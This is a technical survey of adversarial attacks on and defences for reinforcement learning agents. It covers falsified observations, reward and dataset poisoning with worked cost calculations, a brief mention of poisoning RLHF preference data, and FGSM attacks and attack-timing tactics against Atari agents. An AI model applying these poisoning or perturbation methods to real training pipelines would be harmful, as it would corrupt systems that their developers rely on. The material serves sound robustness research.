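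The bound is much less useful for ordinary tasks, where agents can often recover, and it depends on the worst state, even if the agent never visits that state. It is also uninformative for an agent that always takes its highest-valued action. If any allowed observation changes the agent's action in any state, D is 1 and the bound is 19,802. Otherwise, D is 0 and the attacker can't cause any loss.

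### From the bound to a training penalty

The bound still suggests training agents with a penalty for large changes in the network's action probabilities between a true observation and a nearby false one. Zhang and colleagues add such a penalty, with a tunable weight, to the usual training objective.

For PPO they replace D_TV with the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which is easier to compute and limits D_TV through the inequality D_TV ≤ √(KL/2). Suppose the policy draws a single motor command from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ. The penalty is then

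½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/σ²

summed over the states in a batch of training data. For a DQN, the penalty instead pushes the network to keep its preferred action ahead of all others by a small margin, whichever allowed observation it sees.

Computing the penalty means finding the worst observation for every state in the batch. One method searches with noisy gradient steps and may miss the worst observation. The other uses a convex relaxation, a simplified version of the network that gives an upper limit on how much the output can change.

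A small penalty doesn't guarantee the theorem's bound, because the penalty sums the changes at states the agent has visited, whereas D is the maximum over all states. The theorem is also useful only for very small changes. With γ = 0.99, shifting the mean of the single motor command by 1.25% of σ gives a D_TV of 0.005, which is enough to make the bound vacuous. A network can also reduce the penalty to zero by ignoring its observations, like the coin-tossing agent, so a large weight on the penalty can make an agent steady but unresponsive.

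### What memory adds

Smoothing the network doesn't always make an agent robust, because the policy itself can be fragile. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2021 in a grid world with a goal and several traps. The agent stored its policy in an exact table instead of a network and reached the goal easily, but an attacker who could shift its observed position by one cell made it run into a trap repeatedly.

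If the attacker's rule ν is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, because each true state now produces observations with fixed probabilities. The best policies for such problems usually need memory. In the grid world, a standard solver found a policy that almost cancelled the attack using only eight memory states. But the solver built that policy against one particular attacker, who could respond by changing the rule.

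To prepare for any attacker, the agent can keep a list of all the true states consistent with its past observations and actions. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, call this list the agent's belief. After each action, the agent works out every state it could have reached, then removes any that could not have produced the new observation.

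Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered cells, and an attacker can shift its reading by one cell. A reading of 5 means the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. After a step to the right, it must be in 5, 6 or 7. If the next reading is 8, the robot must be in 7, 8 or 9. Only cell 7 is in both lists, so the two false readings have revealed the robot's exact position. If both readings had been correct, 5 and then 6, cells 5, 6 and 7 would all have remained possible.

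The agent then chooses the action a with the highest worst-case value, which is the minimum of Q(m, a) over all states m in the belief M. If a short route is worth 10 in one possible state and −10 in another, and a longer route is worth 6 in both, the agent takes the longer route. Without memory, it must guard against every state within ε of the observation, and some of these are as far as 2ε from its true state. In large tasks, M takes too much computation to find exactly, so Sun and Zheng use a recurrent network to estimate a set of possible states, which may not include the true one.

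Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that a policy that is best from every starting state may not exist, even with unlimited memory. Their proof uses the three-state example. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can earn 100 by moving once and then staying forever, ignoring its observations. An agent that knows it starts in state 2 can earn 100 by staying from the outset. If the agent doesn't know where it started, the attacker can show it the same thing in both cases, so no first action is right for both. They also prove that a best policy does exist once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed.

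They computed such policies for a 12-step version of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, with two similar starting screens. The game's value was 0.857 without an attacker. With an attacker, it was 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered more than half of the loss. Computing exact solutions is feasible only for short tasks. In their tests on randomly generated games, every two extra steps made the computation take 20 to 30 times longer.

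### Worst-case learning and worst-case acting

Sun and Zheng's agent reasons about the worst case both when it updates its Q-values in training and when it chooses actions after deployment. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests which of the two protects it. If doing so in training were enough, a developer could drop the compute-intensive search after deployment.

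They compared Sun and Zheng's full method, pessimistic Q-learning, with PB-GT, which gathers experience in the same way, under attack and with cautious actions, but updates its Q-values by the ordinary rule. They then tested both sets of Q-values with two rules for choosing actions. The greedy rule takes the action with the highest value for the observed state, as if the observation were true. The worst-case rule uses the belief.

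The main test was a 5 × 5 grid where each step costs 1, reaching the gold earns 10 and hitting the bomb costs 10. An episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent has reached neither. The attacker can shift the observed position by one cell. The researchers trained 21 attackers, including six that could see the agent's belief, and repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds. The average returns were:

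| Q-values | Acting rule | No attacker | Attackers trained against that combination | Worst case for each seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |

The last column shows each seed's lowest return across all 21 attackers and the test with no attacker. On this measure, the acting rule mattered most. Switching from greedy to worst-case acting improved the result on 90% of seeds for the pessimistic Q-values and 76% for PB-GT. When both used the worst-case rule, the pessimistic Q-values beat PB-GT on 65% of seeds. Cautious training followed by greedy acting gave little or no protection.

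Most of these losses come from wandering. Hitting the bomb reduces the agent's total reward by only 10, but an attacker that keeps the agent going in circles can reduce it by up to 1,000. None of the defences reliably prevented this. The full method averaged −159 against attackers that could not see its belief and −435 against those that could. PB-GT with worst-case acting did no better against belief-aware attackers trained to target it than the standard agent did against attackers trained to target that agent.

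The worst-case rule also greatly lowered returns when there was no attacker, and the full method averaged −687. As in the corridor, honest observations left the agent unsure of its position. It had 3.6 possible cells on average, compared with 2.5 under attack, and some of them were often next to the bomb. It was so cautious that 70% of its episodes without an attacker ran to the 1,000-step limit. With greedy acting the median return was 7, so the pessimistic Q-values were usually not the cause of the low returns.

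Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the drop in score was so large because an error of one cell is large on such a small grid. Sun and Zheng had found much smaller drops on Atari games, from 21 to 19.9 on Pong and from 34 to 28.8 on Freeway. On a continuous version of the grid with smaller errors, the full method scored 3.7 without an attacker and 2.0 under a search-based attack, while the standard agent fell from 4.1 to −20.8. An agent that considered the worst case over all nearby states, without using memory to narrow them down, scored even lower under attack, at −26.0.

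The clearest evidence for worst-case acting comes from CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps. Random sensor noise reduced a standard agent's average from 500 steps to 291. When the researchers changed only the rule it used to choose actions, it balanced the pole for all 500 steps. Each decision took about 34 times as long, but still only about a millisecond. The method also needed an exact model of how the cart and pole move. In a test with two seeds, its protection weakened sharply when the researchers doubled the permitted error.

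### Whether robustness must cost ordinary performance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that cases like the three-state example, where an agent must give up some ordinary performance to withstand attacks, are rare. They assume that no allowed false observation changes which action is best. Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack, because the attacker can make the agent take the best action for a nearby state, which is also the best action for the true state.

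Taken literally, this assumption is very strong. If the possible states form a continuous range, steps smaller than ε connect any state to any other. The best action would have to stay the same at each step, so one action would be best everywhere. The assumption can hold exactly only if gaps wider than ε separate states with different best actions. This is more plausible for video games, where moving a ball by one pixel changes the image far more than a faint perturbation does.

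Li and colleagues reply that the exceptions lie close to states where two actions are equally good or where values jump, and that they make up a tiny share of all states in complex tasks. But these exceptions can still matter if the agent has to pass through them, as on a narrow bridge, or if the attacker can steer it there.

Trained agents are fragile even if the optimal policy is robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to how developers measure errors in the Q-values. Ordinary training reduces something like the average error, which can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong in small regions of its input. They construct a task in which such a network acts well almost everywhere, yet every state has a nearby observation that triggers a wrong action. Keeping the largest error small prevents this, so they train the network to minimize an approximation of the largest error.

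In December 2025, an overlapping group, Li, Lv and colleagues, returned to the question for policy-gradient methods in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They accept that ordinary and worst-case training share the same best policy under this assumption, but show that in practice the two reach different policies. Both methods improve a policy in small steps and can stop at one that no small change improves. Worst-case training lowers the score of every fragile policy, which leaves the robust policies separated by low-scoring ones. In a task with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of starting policies.

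Their remedy, BARPO, trains against an attacker that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, instead of one that minimises its return. It also mixes in some ordinary training. They tested it on four simulated robots, using six attacks. Each cell gives the average return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging attack:

| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | BARPO |
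|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training reduced ordinary performance by between 32% and 72%. BARPO avoided most of that loss and performed better under attack on all four robots, so much of the apparent trade-off came from the training method.

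BARPO's agents still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the most damaging attack. They would have lost nothing if the assumption held and training had found the shared best policy. Training may not have found that policy, or the assumption may fail for these robots. The second explanation is plausible because the best motor command usually changes at least slightly with the robot's position and speed.

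## Proofs about corrupted rewards: when an attack can succeed and what it costs

An attacker who falsifies observations has to keep doing so, because the agent acts normally again once it receives correct observations. Corrupting rewards during training changes the agent's policy, so the agent can keep making the same mistake after the attack ends. Rewards are also often easy for attackers to access. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that recommender systems learn from clicks, purchases and viewing time, which hostile users can manipulate.

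Most proofs about corrupted rewards consider an attacker who wants the agent to learn a particular target policy. They establish whether the attacker can succeed and how much it must change the rewards to do so.

### How a changed reward spreads backwards

Suppose an agent at a fork can go right, which earns 1 immediately and ends the episode, or left, which earns 10 three steps later. With γ = 0.9, left is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the agent should go left. An attacker wants to make right look better than left by 0.1, so that the agent goes right despite small estimation errors.

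The attacker can add 6.39 to the reward for right, which makes right worth 7.39. The attacker could also cut the late reward by about 8.77, from 10 to 1.23, which makes left worth 0.9.

The second change takes time to reach the fork. In Q-learning, a reward directly affects only the estimate for the action that earned it. The estimate for the action before that changes on a later visit, when the agent uses the new value in its Bellman update. Suppose the agent already knows the true values and replaces each old estimate completely at every update. These are its estimates as it keeps going left:

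| | Left at the fork | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| After 1 trip | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 1.23 |
| After 2 trips | 7.29 | 8.1 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| After 3 trips | 7.29 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| After 4 trips | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

The agent turns right on its fifth trip, after the attacker has changed the reward by 8.77 four times. An agent that updates its estimates more gradually would need more trips.

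Discounting also shrinks the effect of a reward change on the value of earlier states, so a cut of 8.77 in the last reward lowers the value at the fork by only 6.39. The attacker could get the same effect with a smaller change by lowering the reward for the first step left from 0 to −6.39. But that is impossible if rewards can't be negative, and several results below depend on such limits.

### Why the cost can grow more slowly than training

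If r is the true reward and r̂ the reward the agent receives, the attack cost is the sum of |r − r̂| over all steps of all T episodes.

An attacker who adds 6.39 to the reward for going right must do so in every episode once the agent goes right, because stopping would let the agent discover that the true reward is only 1. An attacker who cuts the late reward has to change it only when the agent goes left, which happens less and less often as the agent learns.

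How often it still goes left depends on its regret, the total return it has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per episode tends to zero. Under the poisoned rewards, the best policy is to go right, and each trip left adds 0.1 to the regret. If the regret grows in proportion to √T, the number of trips left can grow no faster than that. With exactly √T trips left, the costs are:

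| Episodes | Adding 6.39 to right in every episode | Cutting 8.77 from left on √T trips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 639 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 63,900 | 877 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,390,000 | 8,770 |

An attacker therefore needs to change the rewards less in total when the learner settles on the best policy quickly. If the agent instead keeps exploring at a fixed rate, going left in 2% of episodes forever, the total change grows in proportion to T, but it averages only 0.18 per episode.

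*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of attackability on this difference. A task is attackable for a given target policy if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. The fork is attackable because the attacker can leave the reward for going right unchanged and make going left look worse.

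### Poisoning stored data

An attacker who edits a fixed dataset before training doesn't have to respond to the agent as it learns. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that estimates rewards and transition probabilities from such data and then computes the best policy. It proves that if the task has finitely many states and actions, and every action appears in the data for every state, the attacker can make the learner adopt any target policy by changing only the rewards.

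The proof uses the Bellman equation in reverse. Rewards determine the best action values, but one can also start from a table of values and solve for the rewards that would produce it:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The attacker can therefore choose a table in which every target action has value 1 and every other action has value 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that produce this table are 0.1 for target actions and −0.9 for all others.

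That attack may change far more than necessary. Ma and colleagues show that finding the smallest attack with a given margin is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve exactly. In one example with two states, the agent earns 1 for staying in its current state and 0 for moving to the other. The data contain one record of each action in each state. To make moving better by 1, the smallest attack swaps the rewards, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0, which changes four rewards by 1 each. Subtracting 1 from all four rewards would be just as large a change, but it would leave the best policy the same.

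They also prove bounds on how much the attacker must change the rewards. Let G be the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the margin the attacker wants. To succeed, the attacker must change at least one reward by ½(1 − γ)G or more, but never needs to change any reward by more than ½(1 + γ)G. In the two-state example G is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9, and the change actually required is 1.

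The total change the attacker must make to the rewards can grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. The learner averages all the rewards recorded for an action, so with 100 records of each action instead of one, the attacker has to shift the sum of those rewards 100 times as far. The attacker can't reduce this total by getting the agent to stop trying the other actions, because the data have already been collected.

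Small changes to rewards can still be enough for an attack to succeed. Ma and colleagues redirected a simulated vehicle to a point one unit away from its proper destination by editing 400 recorded rewards. The change had an L2 norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. In a maze, the change had a norm of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. The largest single change was an increase of about 2.14 at the goal. Among the other rewards, the attack changed those near the start more, because discounting weakens their effect less. For preference data, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how many human judgements an attacker must reverse.

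### When the attacker can change each reward only slightly

Zhang, Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ while a Q-learning agent trains. Their example is a row of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns −0.1, reaching the goal earns an extra 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is on the leftmost square.

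The best policy has a value of 0.385 from that square. Walking into the wall once wastes a step and lowers the value by 0.139. But an agent that has learned to do it every time never leaves the square, and its value falls to −1. This total loss of 1.385 is ten times the loss from a single mistake. The performance difference lemma gives the same figure, since the agent loses 0.139 at every step over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps.

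To find out how large Δ must be, consider an attacker who adds Δ to every reward. All values then rise by Δ/(1 − γ), and Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that no sequence of permitted changes can shift a value by more than this in the long run. To reverse a gap between two actions, the attacker can at best lower one value by Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the other by the same amount. The attack must therefore fail in the long run if

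Δ < ½(1 − γ) × gap

where the gap is the largest shortfall of a target action in any state. For the row of squares, this threshold is 0.0069.

They also prove that an attack exists whenever Δ exceeds ½(1 + γ) × gap, which is 0.132 here. The attacker raises the values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers those of the other actions by the same amount, and uses the Bellman equation to compute the rewards that would produce these new values. These rewards differ from the true ones by at most Δ.

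For the same gap, the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one when γ = 0.9, and 199 times when γ = 0.99. There is no proof of whether attacks succeed between the two thresholds. In experiments on the row of squares, attacks succeeded with Δ = 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than it needs to be. The proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate falls over time in a suitable way.

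The time an attack takes depends heavily on whether the attacker can see the agent's current Q-values. A fixed attack changes the reward for each action by a set amount, while an adaptive attack also responds to the Q-values. With Δ = 0.2, the fixed attack left the agent's Q-values in conflict with the target policy for about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps, and the best fixed attacks improved only a little with a larger Δ. With Δ = 1, an adaptive attack reduced the conflict to about 30 steps, and a version improved by reinforcement learning reduced it to 13.

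The fixed attack is slow because it has to wait until the agent happens to visit the states where its behaviour must change. With random exploration, the wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attack leads the agent to those states by temporarily rewarding moves in the right direction. It targets the state furthest from the starting point first, then nearer ones, without disturbing what the agent has already learned.

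This works well only if Δ is large and the attacker targets only a few states. With two actions and a 10% exploration rate, one term in the proven bound grows 20-fold for each additional target state. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the number of steps on which the agent's estimates conflict with the target policy. This number can be small even when the total change to the rewards is large. With Δ = 0.2, the fixed attack makes walking into the wall attractive by adding 0.135 to its reward. The attacker must add this amount every time the agent walks into the wall, so the total change keeps growing during training.

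### When rewards have a fixed range

Rakhsha and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who can change both the rewards and the dynamics of the training environment, as someone who controls a simulator might. At the fork, such an attacker could make going left worth 0.9 without changing any reward, by sending the agent to a dead end 88% of the times it goes left.

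Extra powers like this matter most when rewards must stay within a fixed range. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies learners whose regret grows at the slowest possible rate. If rewards can take any value, an attacker who changes only rewards can make any such learner follow any target policy, with an attack cost that grows no faster than √T. If rewards have a fixed range, the same attacker cannot force some target policies within that limit.

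A two-step task shows why. Suppose all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. The attacker wants the agent to choose action A, which earns 0.1 and, in 30% of episodes, leads to a room with a prize of 1. Action B earns 0.5 and leads to the same room in 70% of episodes. Otherwise the agent ends up in an empty room and earns nothing more. The expected total reward is 0.4 for A and 1.2 for B.

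The attacker can cut B's immediate reward to 0, but B is still worth 0.7 because of the prize. Adding more than 0.3 to A would work, but the attacker would have to do this in every episode. Cutting the prize by more than 0.75 would also work, but an agent that follows A still finds the prize in 30% of episodes, so the attacker would have to change rewards by at least 0.225 per episode on average. Either way, the total change grows in proportion to training time.

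Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker who can change both rewards and actions again needs only a cost proportional to √T, even without knowing the task's rewards or transition probabilities. In the two-step task, such an attacker can carry out A whenever the agent chooses B and report a reward of 0. B then appears to be worth 0.3, less than A's 0.4, and the attacker incurs a cost only when the agent tries B.

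### A test for attackability in linear MDPs

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general test for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has d numerical features, φ(s, a). The reward at step h is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a)·θₕ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. A task with finitely many states and actions is a special case with one feature per state-action pair.

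The test is an optimisation problem that looks for false reward weights θ† that make the target policy π† as attractive as possible:

maximise ε, subject to

1. Q†ₕ(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†ₕ(s, a) + ε for every action a other than π†(s)
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ
3. ‖θ†ₕ‖₂ ≤ √d

The first two constraints apply to every state that the target policy can reach at step h, and the third applies at every step. Q† is the action value under the false rewards.

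The first constraint requires the target action to beat every alternative by at least ε in each of these states. The second keeps the rewards for target actions at their true values, so the attacker changes no rewards while the agent follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false weights. The problem is convex, so in a task with finitely many states and actions, standard software can find the largest possible margin, ε*. By the theorem, the task is attackable for that target policy if and only if ε* is greater than zero.

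If ε* is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the task intrinsically robust. An attack may still work, but there is a standard learner, with no special defences, against which any successful attack requires an amount of reward corruption that grows in proportion to T.

The two-step task is intrinsically robust for action A. With the rewards for A and for the prize fixed at their true values, the lowest possible value for B is 0.7, so ε* = 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. This robustness depends on the range of allowed rewards, because an attacker who could report −0.4 for B would lower B's value to 0.3 and succeed.

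The third constraint doesn't rule out such negative rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give ε* = −0.1 for a two-step, finite-state counterexample by Rangi and colleagues. That figure only makes sense if the false rewards must also lie between 0 and 1, as rewards do in their definition of a linear MDP. A task that is robust under one limit on rewards can therefore be attackable under a looser one.

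Shared features can also make a task robust. Suppose an episode has one step and starts in either of two states. The target action has features (1, 0) in the first state, where its reward is 0.2, and (0, 1) in the second, where its reward is 0.8. The second constraint then fixes the weights at 0.2 and 0.8. If another action in the first state has features (0.5, 0.5), its reward must be 0.5, which is more than the target action's 0.2. The attacker can't make this action look worse without changing the target action's reward in one of the two states.

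### Why the sign of the margin decides the outcome

If ε* is positive, the solution provides the attack. The attacker reports the false reward whenever the agent takes a non-target action or is in a state that the target policy never reaches, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. The target policy then looks best to the agent, and each departure from it adds at least ε* to the agent's regret, so an agent with total regret R can depart at most R/ε* times. The attack cost of each false report is bounded, so the total cost grows more slowly than T whenever the regret does.

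To show that a negative ε* makes a task robust, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that resists every attack whose total change to the rewards is small. They use LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that fits a linear function to the action values and adds a bonus to actions whose values are still uncertain.

Suppose an attack made this learner follow the target policy almost all the time, with total corruption that grows more slowly than T. The learner would collect a number of target rewards proportional to T, so the average corruption per reward would shrink towards zero and its estimates for the target actions would approach their true values. It would still choose those actions, even though the bonus favours the alternatives it has rarely tried. Its estimates would then be false weights that satisfy the constraints with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the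 assumption that ε* is negative.

The example with shared features is a small case of this. The attacker can report 0 each time the agent tries the action with features (0.5, 0.5). But the learner fits the same two weights to all its data, so thousands of honest rewards for the target action outweigh a few false ones.

The argument for a margin of exactly zero is less complete. It covers only attacks of the form that the optimisation problem describes.

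The theorem has several other limits:

- **It guarantees only that some learner resists.** The proof uses a version of LSVI-UCB with stronger regularisation than usual, and another algorithm might be cheap to attack on the same task. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, for example, would not benefit from shared features.
- **It concerns one exact target policy.** An attacker who would accept any of several harmful policies may succeed even if one of them is out of reach. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to sets of policies, but only if all the policies in a set can reach the same states. Otherwise one has to test them separately.
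- **It assumes a white-box attacker.** This makes a finding of robustness stronger, since an attacker who knows less can do no better. But a finding that a task is attackable may overstate the danger from someone who doesn't know the rewards and transition probabilities.

For attackers without this knowledge, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage attack. The attacker spends about √T episodes steering the agent towards the target policy while gathering data, then uses the data to design lasting penalties for the other actions. They prove that the cost grows like T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, though the bound also grows with the number of states, the number of features and the horizon. The proof requires further assumptions, including one about how well the learner copes with the switch between stages. An attacker's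 failure to find suitable penalties doesn't show that the task is robust.

### Tests on learned representations

Most realistic tasks aren't linear in any obvious set of features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task is approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks and to FrozenLake, a small grid world. The attacker wanted the Half-Cheetah robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, a pendulum to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright, and the FrozenLake agent to miss its goal.

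CTRL produces different features each time it runs, and for every task some sets of features gave a positive margin and others did not. The researchers collected 100 of each kind per task and attacked a learner on each for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attack cost levelled off and whether the agent ended up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the result matched the prediction:

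| Task | Predicted attackable: cost levelled off | Predicted attackable: agent adopted the behaviour | Predicted robust: cost kept growing | Predicted robust: agent did not adopt the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The results are good evidence that a positive margin predicts a successful attack, but weaker evidence that an agent is robust when the margin isn't positive, because the researchers used only the attack that their own optimisation problem produces. There is no reason to expect that attack to work without a positive margin, and its failure doesn't rule out a different attack succeeding. The agent still adopted the attacker's behaviour in 12% of the MountainCar cases that the test had labelled robust.

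The same task could receive either label, so the test measures the robustness of a set of features and a target policy together. A developer can't conclude from it that the Half-Cheetah task itself is safe. The experiments also don't show how common robust features are, because the researchers tuned CTRL and stopped its training early to get enough of each kind.

Another experiment used randomly generated linear MDPs to test how errors in the attacker's or developer's model affect the label. With the largest errors in the reward weights, at least 98% of labels stayed the same when the true margin was more than 0.1 from zero, but only 60% did when it was closer. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed a label. Even small errors in the features often did, which is a serious weakness for a test that relies on learned features.

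### Defences with guarantees

The lower threshold of Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggests defending an agent by designing rewards so that the best action in every state is much better than the others. To guarantee that the agent still learns the best policy when an attacker can change each reward by up to Δ, the gap between the best and second-best actions must exceed 2Δ/(1 − γ) in every state. For Δ = 0.1, this threshold is 2 when γ = 0.9 and 20 when γ = 0.99. Multiplying all rewards by ten would widen the gaps, but helps only if Δ stays the same.

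Many tasks can't meet this condition because a single wrong action often reduces the total reward only slightly. An occasional mistake or false observation therefore does little harm in these tasks. But the small difference in reward between right and wrong actions also makes the tasks easier to poison, and an agent that has learned a slightly worse action may repeat it forever, like the one that keeps walking into the wall.

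An agent can also accept that the rewards it sees may be false and choose a policy that does well under every set of true rewards that an attacker could plausibly have changed into them. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) develops this idea for an attacker who makes the smallest change that gives the target policy a chosen margin over other policies.

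Suppose an agent must choose once between A, with an observed reward of 1, and B, with an observed reward of 0.9. It suspects that an attacker changed the rewards to make A's exceed B's by 0.1. The smallest such change, measured by the L2 norm, raises A's reward and lowers B's by the same amount t. The true rewards are therefore 1 − t for A and 0.9 + t for B, where t is unknown and is zero if there was no attack.

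Always choosing A could go very badly if t is large. Choosing between A and B by a fair coin toss earns 0.95 on average whatever t is, because any loss on A is matched by a gain on B. No other policy guarantees as much. If there was no attack, the agent earns only 0.05 less than it could have.

The guarantee can still leave the agent far from the best possible result. If t = 5, B's true reward is 5.9, but the coin still yields only 0.95. The defence also depends on predicting what the attacker will do. An agent that expects a margin of exactly 0.1 would treat a gap of 0.2 as genuine, so an attacker who knows this can get past the defence by changing the rewards slightly more than necessary. The agent can instead distrust every gap up to some larger limit, but it will then hedge more often when the rewards are uncorrupted.

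## Experiments that falsify what an agent observes

The proofs about falsified observations give upper bounds on how much return an agent can lose to an attack, but the bounds are usually too loose to predict a particular agent's loss. Researchers measure that loss by training an agent in a simulator, falsifying its observations, and comparing its return with and without the attack. A large drop shows that the agent is vulnerable, but a small one is weaker evidence of robustness because a better attack might lower the return further.

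### The first attacks on game-playing agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents to play the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using DQN and two policy-gradient algorithms, TRPO and A3C. They then attacked the agents by altering every frame with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a quick way to fool image classifiers.

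FGSM needs a loss that rises as the network becomes less sure of the right answer. An agent has no labelled right answer, so Huang and colleagues assumed that its preferred action was correct. Let x be the observation, θ the network's weights, y its action probabilities, and J(θ, x, y) the usual classification loss. The attacker adds this perturbation to the observation:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

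The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes every pixel's value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes one gradient calculation per frame.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. Each observation consisted of four 84 × 84 images, or 28,224 pixel values. If the network were linear, with weights of equal size, FGSM would push all 28,224 values in the harmful direction, while random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their total effect would typically equal that of only √28,224 = 168 values pushed in the harmful direction, so FGSM would be 168 times as strong. Real networks aren't linear, but *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) reported a similar contrast on Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 had little effect on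 the agent, while FGSM defeated it with much smaller changes.

Huang and colleagues often cut the agent's return by half or more with ε = 0.001, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the perturbation. The change is invisible to people, and an attacker could not produce it by altering the scene in front of a camera. The attacker has to change the numbers inside the software, just before the network reads them. Most of the experiments below also place the attacker between the sensor and the agent, so they are poor evidence about attacks on physical sensors.

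For the same total perturbation budget, attacks usually did the most damage when they made large changes to a few pixels. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one.

Attacks could also work without access to the victim's weights. Perturbations computed for one agent harmed other agents trained on the same game from different random starting weights. They also harmed agents trained with a different algorithm, though less.

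### Choosing when to strike

Altering every frame makes an attack easier to detect, and many of the changes don't hurt the agent's performance. In Pong, for example, a wrong move doesn't affect the score when the ball is far from the paddle.

Kos and Song altered a frame only when the agent's own value estimate exceeded a threshold, which tended to happen when the agent was close to scoring. This method altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, which altered about 125. They also found that an attacker who alters every frame can save computation by computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it in between, without making the attack less effective.

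Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, timed their attack by how strongly the agent prefers one action. At each step, the attacker computes

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

which is the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions. For a DQN, the attacker first converts the action values into probabilities. If c(s) is below a threshold β, the attacker leaves the frame alone. Otherwise, it searches for a small perturbation that makes the agent choose the action it liked least. Raising β makes the attacks rarer.

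In tests on five Atari games with agents trained by DQN and A3C, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the return, on average, as much as attacking all of them.

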